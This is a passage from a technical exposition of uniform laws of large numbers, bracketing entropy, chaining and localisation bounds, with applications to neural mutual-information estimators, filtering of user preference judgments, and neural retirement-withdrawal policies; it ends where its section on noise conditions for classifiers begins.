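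We can always enlarge the class slowly enough with the sample size that the uniform deviation tends to zero. For each $k$, choose a sample size $N_k$ such that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$, the uniform deviation over $\mathcal{F}_k$ is at most $1/k$ at every sample size from $N_k$ onwards. The uniform strong law for $\mathcal{F}_k$ guarantees that $N_k$ exists, and we can choose $N_k$ to increase with $k$. Let $k(n)$ be the largest $k$ with $N_k \le n$. The failure probabilities $2^{-k}$ have a finite sum, so by the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one, only finitely many failures occur and the deviation over $\mathcal{F}_{k(n)}$ tends to zero. If the approximation and optimisation errors also tend to zero, the expected loss of the trained model tends to $R^*$.

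The numbers $N_k$ depend on the unknown $P$, so the developer cannot use this argument to choose a schedule. For bounded losses, a schedule $k(n)$ suffices if the bracketing entropy of $\mathcal{F}_{k(n)}$ grows more slowly than $n$ at every bracket size. The next section derives explicit rates from this condition.

### A network that estimates mutual information

The mutual information of two random quantities $X$ and $Z$ measures how strongly they depend on each other. Let $P$ now be the joint distribution of the pair, and let $Q$ be the distribution the pair would have if $X$ and $Z$ were independent. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$,

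$$I(X;Z) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = P \log\frac{dP}{dQ},$$

where $dP/dQ$ is the ratio of the densities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator called MINE that trains a neural network for this purpose. It starts from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan:

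$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_T \big\{ P\,T - \log Q\,e^{T} \big\}.$$

The supremum is over functions $T$ for which both expectations are finite, and $T^* = \log(dP/dQ)$ attains it when it is one of these functions. MINE restricts $T$ to networks $T_\theta$. It replaces $P$ by an average over $n$ real pairs and $Q$ by an average over shuffled pairs, which combine the $X$ of one data point with the $Z$ of another. Gradient ascent then searches for

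$$\hat I_n = \sup_{\theta}\big\{ P_n T_\theta - \log Q_n e^{T_\theta} \big\}.$$

Because of the logarithm, this objective is not an average loss, so the excess-risk inequality does not apply directly. The consistency proof still has the same structure. It treats the shuffled pairs as independent draws from $Q$.

1. **Approximation.** For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some network size and some bound on the weights bring the supremum over $\theta$, with exact expectations, to within $\varepsilon/2$ of $I(X;Z)$. This uses the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough networks can approximate any integrable function.

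2. **Estimation.** Two suprema differ by at most the largest difference between their objectives, so the estimation error is at most
$$\sup_\theta |P_n T_\theta - P T_\theta| + \sup_\theta \big|\log Q_n e^{T_\theta} - \log Q e^{T_\theta}\big|.$$

3. **Remove the logarithm.** Belghazi and colleagues assume that the data and the weights both lie in compact sets. Then $|T_\theta| \le M$ for some $M$, and both averages of $e^{T_\theta}$ lie between $e^{-M}$ and $e^{M}$. On that interval the logarithm has slope at most $e^M$, so the second term is at most $e^M \sup_\theta |Q_n e^{T_\theta} - Q e^{T_\theta}|$.

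4. **Apply the uniform law twice.** By the compactness lemma, the functions $T_\theta$ satisfy the strong law under $P$ and the functions $e^{T_\theta}$ satisfy it under $Q$. The constants $M$ and $e^M$ are envelopes.

With probability one, the estimate is therefore eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the true mutual information. The network depends on $\varepsilon$ but stays fixed as $n$ grows. Belghazi and colleagues state a stronger conclusion, that there is a single sample size $N$ beyond which the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability one. The strong law does not give this, because the sample size needed depends on the data sequence.

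### Unbounded data and the envelope of $e^T$

For ReLU networks on unbounded data, the section on parametric classes gave the envelopes $a + b|x|$ for $T_\theta$ and $e^{a+b|x|}$ for $e^{T_\theta}$. The second can have an infinite mean even if $|x|$ has a finite mean. If $|x|$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then $e^{b|x|}$ has mean $1/(1-b)$ for $b < 1$ and infinite mean for $b \ge 1$, so the law may fail for networks with larger weights. If $|x|$ is log-normal, the mean of $e^{b|x|}$ is infinite for every $b > 0$. If $|x|$ has sub-Gaussian tails, which fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^2/K^2}$ for some $K$, the mean is finite for every $b$.

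In MINE the distribution $Q$ inherits its tails from the data. REMEDI, the entropy estimator of Nilsson and colleagues, uses a $Q$ that the researcher chooses. If $Q$ has density $q$, the entropy of the data distribution is

$$H(P) = -P\log q - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

They fit a mixture of Gaussians $Q$ to the data and train a network on the Donsker-Varadhan formula to estimate the remaining divergence. A Gaussian mixture is sub-Gaussian, so the envelope condition holds by design. Their introduction lists sub-Gaussian data as an assumption, but the proof requires only $Q$ to be sub-Gaussian. It requires $P$ to have a finite first moment and a finite divergence from $Q$. The finite divergence already implies the finite first moment, by the Donsker-Varadhan formula with $T = c|x|^2$ and a small $c$.

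The logarithm causes a separate problem, because its slope is unbounded near zero and some network might make the average of $e^{T}$ very small. Since $T_\theta \ge -a - b|x|$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$Q_m e^{T_\theta} \;\ge\; \exp\big(-a - b\,Q_m|x|\big)$$

for a sample of size $m$ from $Q$. The right-hand side involves only one function, $|x|$, whose average converges by the ordinary law. The lower bound therefore holds for all networks simultaneously.

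The theorem guarantees that, for any $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, the error of a large enough network eventually falls below $\varepsilon$. In one experiment, Nilsson and colleagues used 50,000 training points from an eight-dimensional distribution with 256 peaks and a true entropy of 2.585 nats. The Gaussian mixture alone gave an estimate of 4.36, and adding the network lowered it to 3.08. The theorem does not give the amount of extra data or the network size needed to remove the remaining error of 0.5.

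### How much information $n$ samples can certify

Belghazi and colleagues also gave a sample size for MINE, which grows only like a power of $M$. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to $e^{T}$ but uses the range of $T$. The range of $e^{T}$ is close to $e^M$, and step 3 above requires an accuracy proportional to $e^{-M}$. Correcting the range and the accuracy in the most direct way replaces a factor of $2M^2$ in the sample size with $8e^{4M}$. For $M = 5$, this factor rises from 50 to about 3.9 billion.

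A sharper analysis could reduce the exponent, but some exponential cost is unavoidable for any method that certifies its answer. Consider a rule that computes a number from $N$ samples and guarantees that, whatever the distribution, this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. McAllester and Stratos prove that if $N \ge 50$, the rule's output is at most

$$2\ln N + 5$$

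with probability at least 0.96, under every distribution. With a million samples the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take about $10^{29}$ samples.

Their proof is simplest for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a known distribution $p$ from a distribution $q$ that we can only sample. They mix a little of $p$ into $q$:

$$\tilde q = \Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)q + \frac1N\,p.$$

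Since $\tilde q \ge p/N$, the divergence of $p$ from $\tilde q$ is at most $\ln N$. With probability at least one quarter, $N$ draws from $\tilde q$ include none from the $p$ part, and they are then distributed exactly like draws from $q$. If a rule exceeded $\ln N$ on samples from $q$ with probability above $4\delta$, it would also exceed $\ln N$ on samples from $\tilde q$ with probability above $\delta$, which would violate its guarantee for $\tilde q$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a sample size exponential in $I(X;Z)$.

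For example, let $X$ consist of 40 random bits and let $Z = X$, so that the mutual information is 27.7 nats. Let $T$ equal 50 if $X = Z$ and 0 otherwise. Every real pair matches, so $P_n T = 50$. A shuffled pair matches with probability $2^{-40}$, so a million independent shuffled pairs almost certainly contain no match, in which case $Q_n e^T = 1$ and the estimate is 50 nats. With exact expectations the same $T$ gives 27.7 nats, because $Q e^T$ is about $4.7 \times 10^9$. Nearly all of that expectation comes from matches, which the sample does not contain.

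The consistency theorem still holds here, because the error tends to zero for each fixed distribution and network. But in this example, matches appear only once the sample has on the order of $2^{40}$ shuffled pairs.

The limit applies to certified lower bounds, so uncertified estimates can still be useful. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, each estimated by minimising a cross-entropy, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Nilsson and colleagues gain from fitting $Q$ first, which in the eight-dimensional experiment left the network a divergence of only about 1.8 nats to estimate, well below $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. *A Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Robust Mutual Information Estimation* (Fazeliasl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difficulty persists when mutual information is large. Its estimator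 replaces the empirical distribution with draws from a Bayesian posterior, which combines the data with a prior and so makes the training objective less variable.

### Learning from users' preferences

Developers often train language models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Chat services can collect these judgments from their users, but some users click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, detect such users by generating the two answers with different models, A and B. Their model of user $j$ is

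$$\Pr(\text{user } j \text{ prefers A's answer}) = \tfrac12 + a_j\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which careful judges prefer A and $a_j$, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. They estimate the distribution of $a_j$ across users, infer each user's attentiveness, and keep only the judgments of attentive users.

The uniform law here concerns a model of users with two or three parameters, and not the language model trained on the filtered data. The main assumptions for a continuous distribution of attentiveness are:

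- The parameter set is compact and convex, and integrable functions bound the first two derivatives of the log-density in the parameters.
- Different parameters give different distributions of attentiveness, and the divergence from the true distribution is strongly convex in the parameters.
- All users share one value of $\mu$, which is known and above one half.

The estimated parameters then converge in probability to the true ones as the numbers of users and of judgments per user grow.

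Cai and Li fit the parameters with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which generally guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. They therefore apply the uniform law to the gradient. Its expected value is zero only near the true parameters, so every stationary point of the training objective is also near them. This argument removes the optimisation error, but it depends on strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

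Knowing $\mu$ matters for identifying the parameters, because a fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ and a user with $a_j = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$ both choose A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of expert judgments. With 50 judgments the standard error is about 0.07. An estimate one standard error too high, 0.67 instead of 0.6, would shrink every estimated $a_j$ by about 40% but barely change their order. They also prove convergence when the shared $\mu$ is unknown, under the extra assumption that no distribution in the family can compensate for a wrong value of $\mu$.

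In their experiments, 400 simulated users each judged 30 to 50 pairs. After Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, was trained on all the judgments in one dataset, a reward model scored its answers above the original model's on 63% of test prompts. Training on filtered judgments instead raised this to 67%, and the gain from filtering in the other settings ranged from one to eight percentage points.

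### Neural policies with unconstrained weights

Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, train networks to make a sequence of decisions. In their main example, one network decides how much a retiree withdraws from savings each year, and another decides how to divide the rest between a risky and a risk-free asset. The objective is the expected total withdrawals plus the average final wealth in the worst 5% of cases. Each data point is a simulated 30-year history of returns.

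The weights can be any real numbers, and the output layers produce only allowed decisions. Instead of bounding the weights, Chen and Dang assume that wealth stays in a bounded interval and that the objective is continuous. Together these give a constant envelope. They also assume that an optimal policy exists and that wealth under that policy lands on the policy's discontinuities with probability zero. This allows policies that switch abruptly between the minimum and maximum withdrawal.

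Their proof separates the errors as above. The approximation error tends to zero as the networks widen. For each fixed width, a uniform law shows that the estimation error tends to zero in probability as the number of simulated histories grows. They assume that training finds the global optimum, so the optimisation error is zero. They conclude that, for any tolerance, every sufficiently wide network comes within that tolerance with high probability if it is trained on enough simulated histories. The number required depends on the width, and the theorem gives no formula for it.

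A constant envelope is not enough for a uniform law when the weights are unbounded, as the functions $\sin(x/\theta)$ showed. Chen and Dang state their law for any continuous rule that updates wealth, which appears to be too general. Suppose next year's wealth is $c + p\sin(y/p)$, where $p$ is the share in the risky asset and $y$ is its return. This rule is continuous even at $p = 0$. But a network with steep enough weights could base the next withdrawal on the sign of the sine, and the uniform deviation would then stay large for the same reason as before.

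The retirement example avoids this problem because wealth there is multiplied by a weighted average of the returns. The Khovanskii theorem that Dooley and colleagues applied to transformers also covers sigmoid networks combined with such products, so the class has finite complexity for arbitrary weights. The simulated returns are unbounded, so wealth violates the boundedness assumption, but the objective is still bounded because it ignores final wealth above a threshold.

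Simulation also guarantees that training and test histories have the same distribution, and generating more histories takes only computing time. Chen and Dang fitted the simulator to Australian returns from 1935 to 2024. The theorem's guarantee applies to retirees only to the extent that future returns follow the simulated distribution.

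## Finite-sample bounds from brackets

The Blum-DeHardt theorem gives no sample size because its proof applies the law of large numbers to the bracket endpoints, and that law gives no rate of convergence. If we replace the law with an inequality that holds at every sample size, the same proof gives an explicit bound on the uniform deviation.

### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

For a fixed loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound of $2e^{-2nt^2}$ on the probability of a deviation of at least $t$ uses only the range of the loss. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of $f(X)$:

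$$\Pr\big(|P_n f - P f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{nt^2}{2(\sigma^2 + t/3)}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|P_n f - P f| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has variance 0.0099. With 10,000 test points and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.36 percentage points, which is larger than the error rate. Bernstein's gives 0.3 points.

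When $t$ is well below $\sigma^2$, Bernstein's bound falls about as fast as the tail of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2/n$. When $t$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, it falls only about as fast as $e^{-3nt/2}$. This slower decay causes the main difficulty in the proofs below.

### The bound at a single scale

Suppose that every loss in the class lies between 0 and 1 and that $N = N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_1(P))$ is finite. We can trim the bracket endpoints to $[0,1]$ without losing any member of the class. The Blum-DeHardt proof showed that $\Delta_n \le D_n(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon$, where $D_n(\varepsilon)$ is the largest deviation among the $2N$ endpoints. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so Hoeffding's inequality gives

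$$\Pr\big(D_n(\varepsilon) \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2N \cdot 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_n \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(4N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

The number of brackets matters only through its logarithm, the bracketing entropy.

For example, take a class with 100 parameters in a ball of radius $R = 10$, whose losses have Lipschitz constant 1 in the parameters. The Lipschitz count for parametric classes bounds the entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ by $100\log(1 + 4 \times 10/0.01) \approx 829$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is

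$$0.01 + \sqrt{\frac{829 + \log 80}{200{,}000}} \;\approx\; 0.01 + 0.065 \;=\; 0.075.$$

A model from this class with a training loss of 0.10 therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.175, regardless of how it was trained. By the excess-risk inequality, the model with the smallest training loss has an expected loss within 0.15 of the lowest in the class.

The confidence level and the choice of $\varepsilon$ have little effect on the bound. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises it by less than 0.001, and using the best $\varepsilon$, about 0.0036, lowers it only to 0.072. The number of parameters and the sample size matter much more. Reducing the bound to 0.01 for this class takes about six million data points, and with a million parameters the bound at $n = 100{,}000$ exceeds 1, which a later section discusses.

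As in Wald's one-sided theorem, a bound on the excess risk needs only the lower endpoints. Kakade, in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities*, uses lower brackets for a one-dimensional classifier. The input lies in $[-1,1]$, which we take to be uniform. The label is 1 above an unknown threshold and $-1$ below it, and random noise flips each label with a fixed probability below one half. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold with the fewest training errors has an error rate within

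$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log\lceil 4\sqrt{n/2}\,\rceil}{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the best possible. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 7.4 percentage points.

### Chaining over finer brackets

The one-scale bound is larger than necessary even for half-lines. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives about 0.025, while the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives 0.0136. The ratio between the two grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

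For richer classes, the bound shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. The bracketing entropy of monotone functions is at most $2.8/\varepsilon$, and balancing $\varepsilon$ against $\sqrt{1/(\varepsilon n)}$ gives a bound of order $n^{-1/3}$. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a single function.

The waste comes from the union bound, which treats every endpoint as a separate function with the full range $[0,1]$. In fact, neighbouring endpoints have nearly the same average on every sample. Chaining uses this fact. Cover the class by $L_2(P)$ brackets of sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14, \dots$, let $N_j$ be the number of brackets of size $2^{-j}$, and let $f_j$ be the lower endpoint of the one that contains $f$. Then

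$$f = f_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}(f_j - f_{j-1}) + (f - f_k).$$

There are at most $N_j N_{j-1} \le N_j^2$ different links $f_j - f_{j-1}$, and each has $L_2(P)$ norm at most $3 \cdot 2^{-j}$. If their deviations had normal tails, the largest would be of order $2^{-j}\sqrt{(\log N_j)/n}$. Adding up the steps gives a sum that approximates an integral, so the uniform deviation would be of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_2(P))}\;d\varepsilon.$$

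This integral is called the bracketing integral. Finer scales have more links, but the links are smaller. For half-lines, the bracketing number in $L_2(P)$ is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the integral is about 1.25, so the extra logarithm in the one-scale bound disappears.

The precise result is a maximal inequality, which bounds the expected value of a supremum. With an envelope $F$ and $\|F\|_{P,2} = \sqrt{P F^2}$, it is

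$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n \;\le\; \frac{C\,\|F\|_{P,2}}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1 \sqrt{1 + \log N_{[\,]}\big(\varepsilon\|F\|_{P,2}, \mathcal{F}, L_2(P)\big)}\;d\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the same for every class and distribution. Van der Vaart (1996), in *New Donsker Classes*, credits it to an unpublished 1989 manuscript by David Pollard and supplies a proof.

For losses between 0 and 1, a bound on the mean of $\Delta_n$ gives a bound on $\Delta_n$ with high probability. Changing one data point changes $\Delta_n$ by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality $\Delta_n$ exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. This extra amount does not depend on the size of the class.

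### Ossiander's theorem

A finite bracketing integral also determines the limiting distribution of the deviations. Ossiander (1987), in *A Central Limit Theorem Under Metric Entropy with $L_2$ Bracketing*, proved a central limit theorem for whole classes of functions. In the form that Pollard (2002), in *Maximal Inequalities via Bracketing with Adaptive Truncation*, gives, it assumes independent data, a square-integrable envelope and

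$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_2(P))}\;d\varepsilon < \infty.$$

The random function $f \mapsto \sqrt n\,(P_n f - P f)$ then converges in distribution, uniformly over the class, to a Gaussian process. Statisticians call such a class Donsker for $P$. Its uniform deviation is of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for a single average.

The theorem allows unbounded functions. Segers applies it to the functions $w(t)1\{x \le t\}$ with $X$ uniform on $[0,1]$, where $w$ is a decreasing weight that tends to infinity at 0 and whose square has a finite integral. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ brackets suffice. If $w(t) = t^{-1/4}$, the error $|F_n(t) - t|$ of the empirical distribution function is at most $t^{1/4}$ times a single random quantity of order $n^{-1/2}$, for all $t$ at once. The bound is therefore ten times smaller at $t = 0.0001$ than at $t = 1$.

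Van der Vaart extends the theorem to functions on an unbounded space by cutting the space into cells. Suppose the space has $d$ dimensions and, on cell $j$, the functions have $\alpha > d/2$ derivatives bounded by $M_j$. For convex cells of bounded size, the class is Donsker if $\sum_j M_j\sqrt{P(\text{cell } j)}$ is finite. The bounds $M_j$ may therefore grow without limit if the cell probabilities shrink quickly enough.

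### Why the proof needs truncation

The chaining argument above assumed that the links have normal tails, but Bernstein's inequality gives such tails only for moderate deviations. For a finite set of $m$ functions $g$, van der Vaart derives from it the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\max_g \sqrt n\,|P_n g - P g| \;\le\; K\Big(\max_g \|g\|_{P,2}\sqrt{\log(1+m)} + \max_g \|g\|_\infty\,\frac{\log(1+m)}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

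The terms with the $L_2$ norm add up to the bracketing integral, but the terms with the sup norm need not shrink as the brackets get finer. For example, the difference between the indicators of two neighbouring half-lines is the indicator of an interval, which has height 1 however short the interval is. The sup-norm term at step $j$ is then of order $(\log N_j)/\sqrt n$, which grows with $j$, so the sum over all steps is infinite.

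At $n = 10{,}000$, the normal approximation fails from the sixth step on. At that step, each interval has probability $4^{-6}$ and contains 2.4 data points on average, which is less than $\log N_6 \approx 8.3$.

The remedy is to end the chain at different depths for different data points. Let $w_j = u_j - l_j$ be the width of the bracket that contains $f$ at step $j$, and suppose that each bracket lies inside the previous one. Set the cap

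$$c_j = 2^{-j}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log N_{j+1}}}.$$

1. **Where every width so far is within its cap, continue the chain.** The next link is at most $c_j$ in height, so its sup-norm contribution is of order $c_j(\log N_{j+1})/\sqrt n = 2^{-j}\sqrt{\log N_{j+1}}$, the same as its $L_2$ contribution.
2. **At the first step where $w_j(x) > c_j$, stop.** The remainder $f - f_j$ lies between 0 and $w_j$. The mean of $w_j$ over the region where it exceeds $c_j$ is at most $P w_j^2/c_j \le 2^{-j}\sqrt{(\log N_{j+1})/n}$, again of the same order.

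The second step would fail for $L_2(P)$ balls, which have no counterpart to $w_j$. According to *Learning and adaptive estimation for marker-dependent counting processes* (2009), Dudley introduced bracketing entropy in 1978, Bass introduced adaptive truncation for partial sums in 1985, and Ossiander introduced it for empirical processes.

At the coarsest scale the only available bracket is the envelope, which leaves one more term. *Uniform central limit theorems for non-stationary processes via relative weak convergence* (2025) writes it out for data whose distribution may change over time. When all the data have distribution $P$, discarding the region where $F > B$ adds at most $2\sqrt n\,P(F\,1\{F > B\})$ to the mean of $\sqrt n\,\Delta_n$. With $B = a\sqrt n$ for a fixed $a > 0$, this envelope term satisfies

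$$\sqrt n\,P\big(F\,1\{F > a\sqrt n\}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}\,P\big(F^2\,1\{F > a\sqrt n\}\big),$$

which tends to zero if $P F^2$ is finite. Ossiander's theorem therefore asks for a square-integrable envelope, where the Blum-DeHardt theorem needed only an integrable one.

Pollard rewrites the argument as a recursion between consecutive scales and obtains an explicit constant of 71 in front of the integral. For the 100-parameter class at $n = 100{,}000$, the resulting bound on $\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n$ is about 1.3, which is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1, while the one-scale bound was 0.075. For a parametric class, chaining removes only a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so with this constant it would give a smaller bound than the one-scale argument only when $n$ has thousands of digits. Chaining is mainly useful for finding the correct rate.

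Pollard's recursion uses probability only through an inequality for finite sets of functions, so it also covers the central limit theorem of Doukhan, Massart and Rio for $\beta$-mixing data, which needs a different norm for the brackets.

### The rate for each entropy exponent

If the bracketing entropy in $L_2(P)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$, the integrand of the entropy integral grows like $\varepsilon^{-a/2}$, and the integral is finite exactly when $a < 2$. The uniform deviation is then of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every such $a$.

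For $a > 2$ we can stop the chain at a smallest size $\varepsilon_0$, as Pollard's theorem allows. The unresolved part $f - f_k$ adds an error of order $\varepsilon_0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^1 \varepsilon^{-a/2}\,d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \varepsilon_0 + \frac{2}{a-2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_0^{\,1-a/2}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The two terms balance at $\varepsilon_0 = n^{-1/a}$, which is also the resulting rate. At $a = 2$ the integral contributes a logarithm.

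| Class | Exponent $a$ | One-scale bound | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone functions on the line | 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| One bounded derivative, two variables | 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\log n$ |
| Two bounded derivatives, eight variables | 4 | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| One bounded derivative, ten variables | 10 | $n^{-1/12}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ |

In the last row, halving the deviation takes 1,024 times as much data. A better proof could not avoid this. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest data point, capped at 1. It changes by at most $|x - y|$ between $x$ and $y$, so it belongs to the class, and its sample average is zero. With a million uniform points in $[0,1]^{10}$, balls of radius 0.2 around the points fill at most 26% of the cube, so $P f \ge 0.74 \times 0.2 \approx 0.15$. The uniform deviation is therefore at least about 0.15.

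### The uniform entropy integral

A second maximal inequality measures the class with covering numbers. Its uniform entropy integral is

$$J(1, \mathcal{F}, L_2) = \sup_Q \int_0^1 \sqrt{1 + \log N\big(\varepsilon\|F\|_{Q,2}, \mathcal{F}, L_2(Q)\big)}\;d\varepsilon,$$

where the supremum is over all distributions $Q$ with finitely many possible values. Under measurability conditions, $\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_n$ is at most a constant times $J(1, \mathcal{F}, L_2)\,\|F\|_{P,2}/\sqrt n$. The proof symmetrises and then chains over covers measured on the sample. Random signs with the data held fixed have normal tails at every scale, so the proof needs no truncation.

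Covering a function class with brackets is harder than covering it with balls of the same size, but the bracketing integral involves only $P$, while the uniform entropy integral has to be finite for every $Q$. Either integral can therefore be finite when the other is infinite.

Van Handel's class of Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension two has a finite uniform entropy integral, but its bracketing numbers can grow arbitrarily fast, depending on the distribution. Conversely, convex subsets of a square have a finite bracketing integral when $P$ has a bounded density, because van der Vaart bounds their $L_2(P)$ bracketing entropy at order $1/\varepsilon$. But convex sets can pick out every subset of $n$ points on a circle. If $Q$ is uniform on those points, the covering number at a small fixed radius grows exponentially with $n$, so its supremum over $Q$ is infinite, and so is the uniform entropy integral.

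Uniform entropy suits networks with unbounded weights, whose Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is finite, and its bounds carry over to many combinations of classes. Bracketing extends more easily to dependent data than uniform entropy does, and it suits classes that are small only under well-behaved distributions.

### Localisation

Localisation, which considers only functions near the best one, gives better bounds on the excess risk than the uniform deviation does. Let $f^*$ be the function in the class with the smallest expected loss, and let $g = f - f^*$. If $f$ and $f^*$ agree on most inputs, $g$ is usually zero, so its average fluctuates little.

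Suppose that for some constant $B$

$$P g^2 \;\le\; B\,P g \qquad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

so that a model with a small excess risk also has a small variance relative to $f^*$. For a class of $N$ losses between 0 and 1, Bernstein's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and $L = \log(N/\delta)$,

$$P g \;\le\; P_n g + \sqrt{\frac{2B\,(P g)\,L}{n}} + \frac{4L}{3n} \qquad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

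The empirical risk minimiser, the function with the smallest training loss, has $P_n g \le 0$. Its excess risk $r = P g$ then appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

$$r \;\le\; (2B + 3)\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The rate is $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

The variance condition holds with $B = 1$ for the 0-1 loss if some classifier in the class is never wrong, because then $f^* = 0$ almost everywhere and $f^2 = f$. Suppose one of 1,024 classifiers fixed in advance is never wrong. The probability that a classifier with error rate $r$ makes no mistakes on 1,000 training points is at most $e^{-1000r}$. So with 95% confidence, every classifier with no training errors has an error rate of at most $\log(1{,}024/0.05)/1{,}000 \approx 1.0\%$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would give a bound of 7.3%.

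For squared error, the condition holds with $B = 4$ if labels and predictions lie in $[0,1]$ and the class contains the true regression function $h_0$. Then $P g = P(h - h_0)^2$ and $|g| \le 2|h - h_0|$, where $h$ is the model's prediction.

Infinite classes need a version of chaining restricted to small functions. For functions between $-1$ and 1 with $L_2(P)$ norm at most $\delta$, van der Vaart and Wellner state the bound

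$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_f \sqrt n\,|P_n f - P f| \;\lesssim\; J_{[\,]}(\delta)\left(1 + \frac{J_{[\,]}(\delta)}{\delta^2\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $J_{[\,]}(\delta)$ is the bracketing integral from 0 to $\delta$ with the constant 1 as envelope. They also proved the counterpart for uniform entropy, where many researchers had thought the stronger control of brackets necessary. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) states a version for Rademacher complexity in which the correction in parentheses is proportional to the largest value of the localised functions. The correction is then smaller if functions that are close in $L_2$ are also close at every point.

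To use the bound, group the functions into shells by excess risk: between $r$ and $2r$, between $2r$ and $4r$, and so on. Kakade calls this peeling. The functions in a shell at level $r$ have $L_2(P)$ distance of order $\sqrt r$ from $f^*$, and training can select one of them only if the deviation over the shell is at least $r$. The excess risk is therefore of order $\delta_n^2$, where $\delta_n$ solves

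$$J_{[\,]}(\delta_n) = \sqrt n\,\delta_n^2.$$

If the entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$ with $a < 2$, then $J_{[\,]}(\delta)$ is of order $\delta^{1 - a/2}$ and the excess risk is of order $n^{-2/(2+a)}$. For monotone functions this is $n^{-2/3}$. For a class with $p$ parameters it is $(p/n)\log(n/p)$, up to constants. With 100 parameters and 100,000 data points this expression is 0.007, but the constants could make the actual bound much larger. For $a > 2$ the smallest scales dominate the integral, and localisation does not improve on the rate $n^{-1/a}$.

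Localisation does not make the generalisation gap itself shrink like $1/n$. A fixed classifier with a 10% error rate has a training error on 100,000 points that fluctuates by about 0.1 percentage points. The gap is smaller only if the loss is small. Panchenko (2001), in *Some extensions of an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis*, proved a bound that interpolates between the two cases. For losses between 0 and 1 with entropy exponent $a < 2$, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-u}$,

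$$P f - P_n f \;\le\; \frac{c}{\sqrt n}\Big((P f)^{\frac12 - \frac a4} + (u\,P f)^{\frac12}\Big) \qquad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $n$. If $P f$ is large, the gap is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the training loss is zero, solving for $P f$ gives $n^{-2/(2+a)}$ again. This version applies to a trained model without any assumption about the best one.

### Fast rates for neural network classifiers

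Real classification problems are rarely free of noise, but the variance condition can hold in a weaker form. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1 at input $x$. An input with $\eta(x)$ near one half is almost a coin flip. The Tsybakov noise condition limits how common such inputs are:

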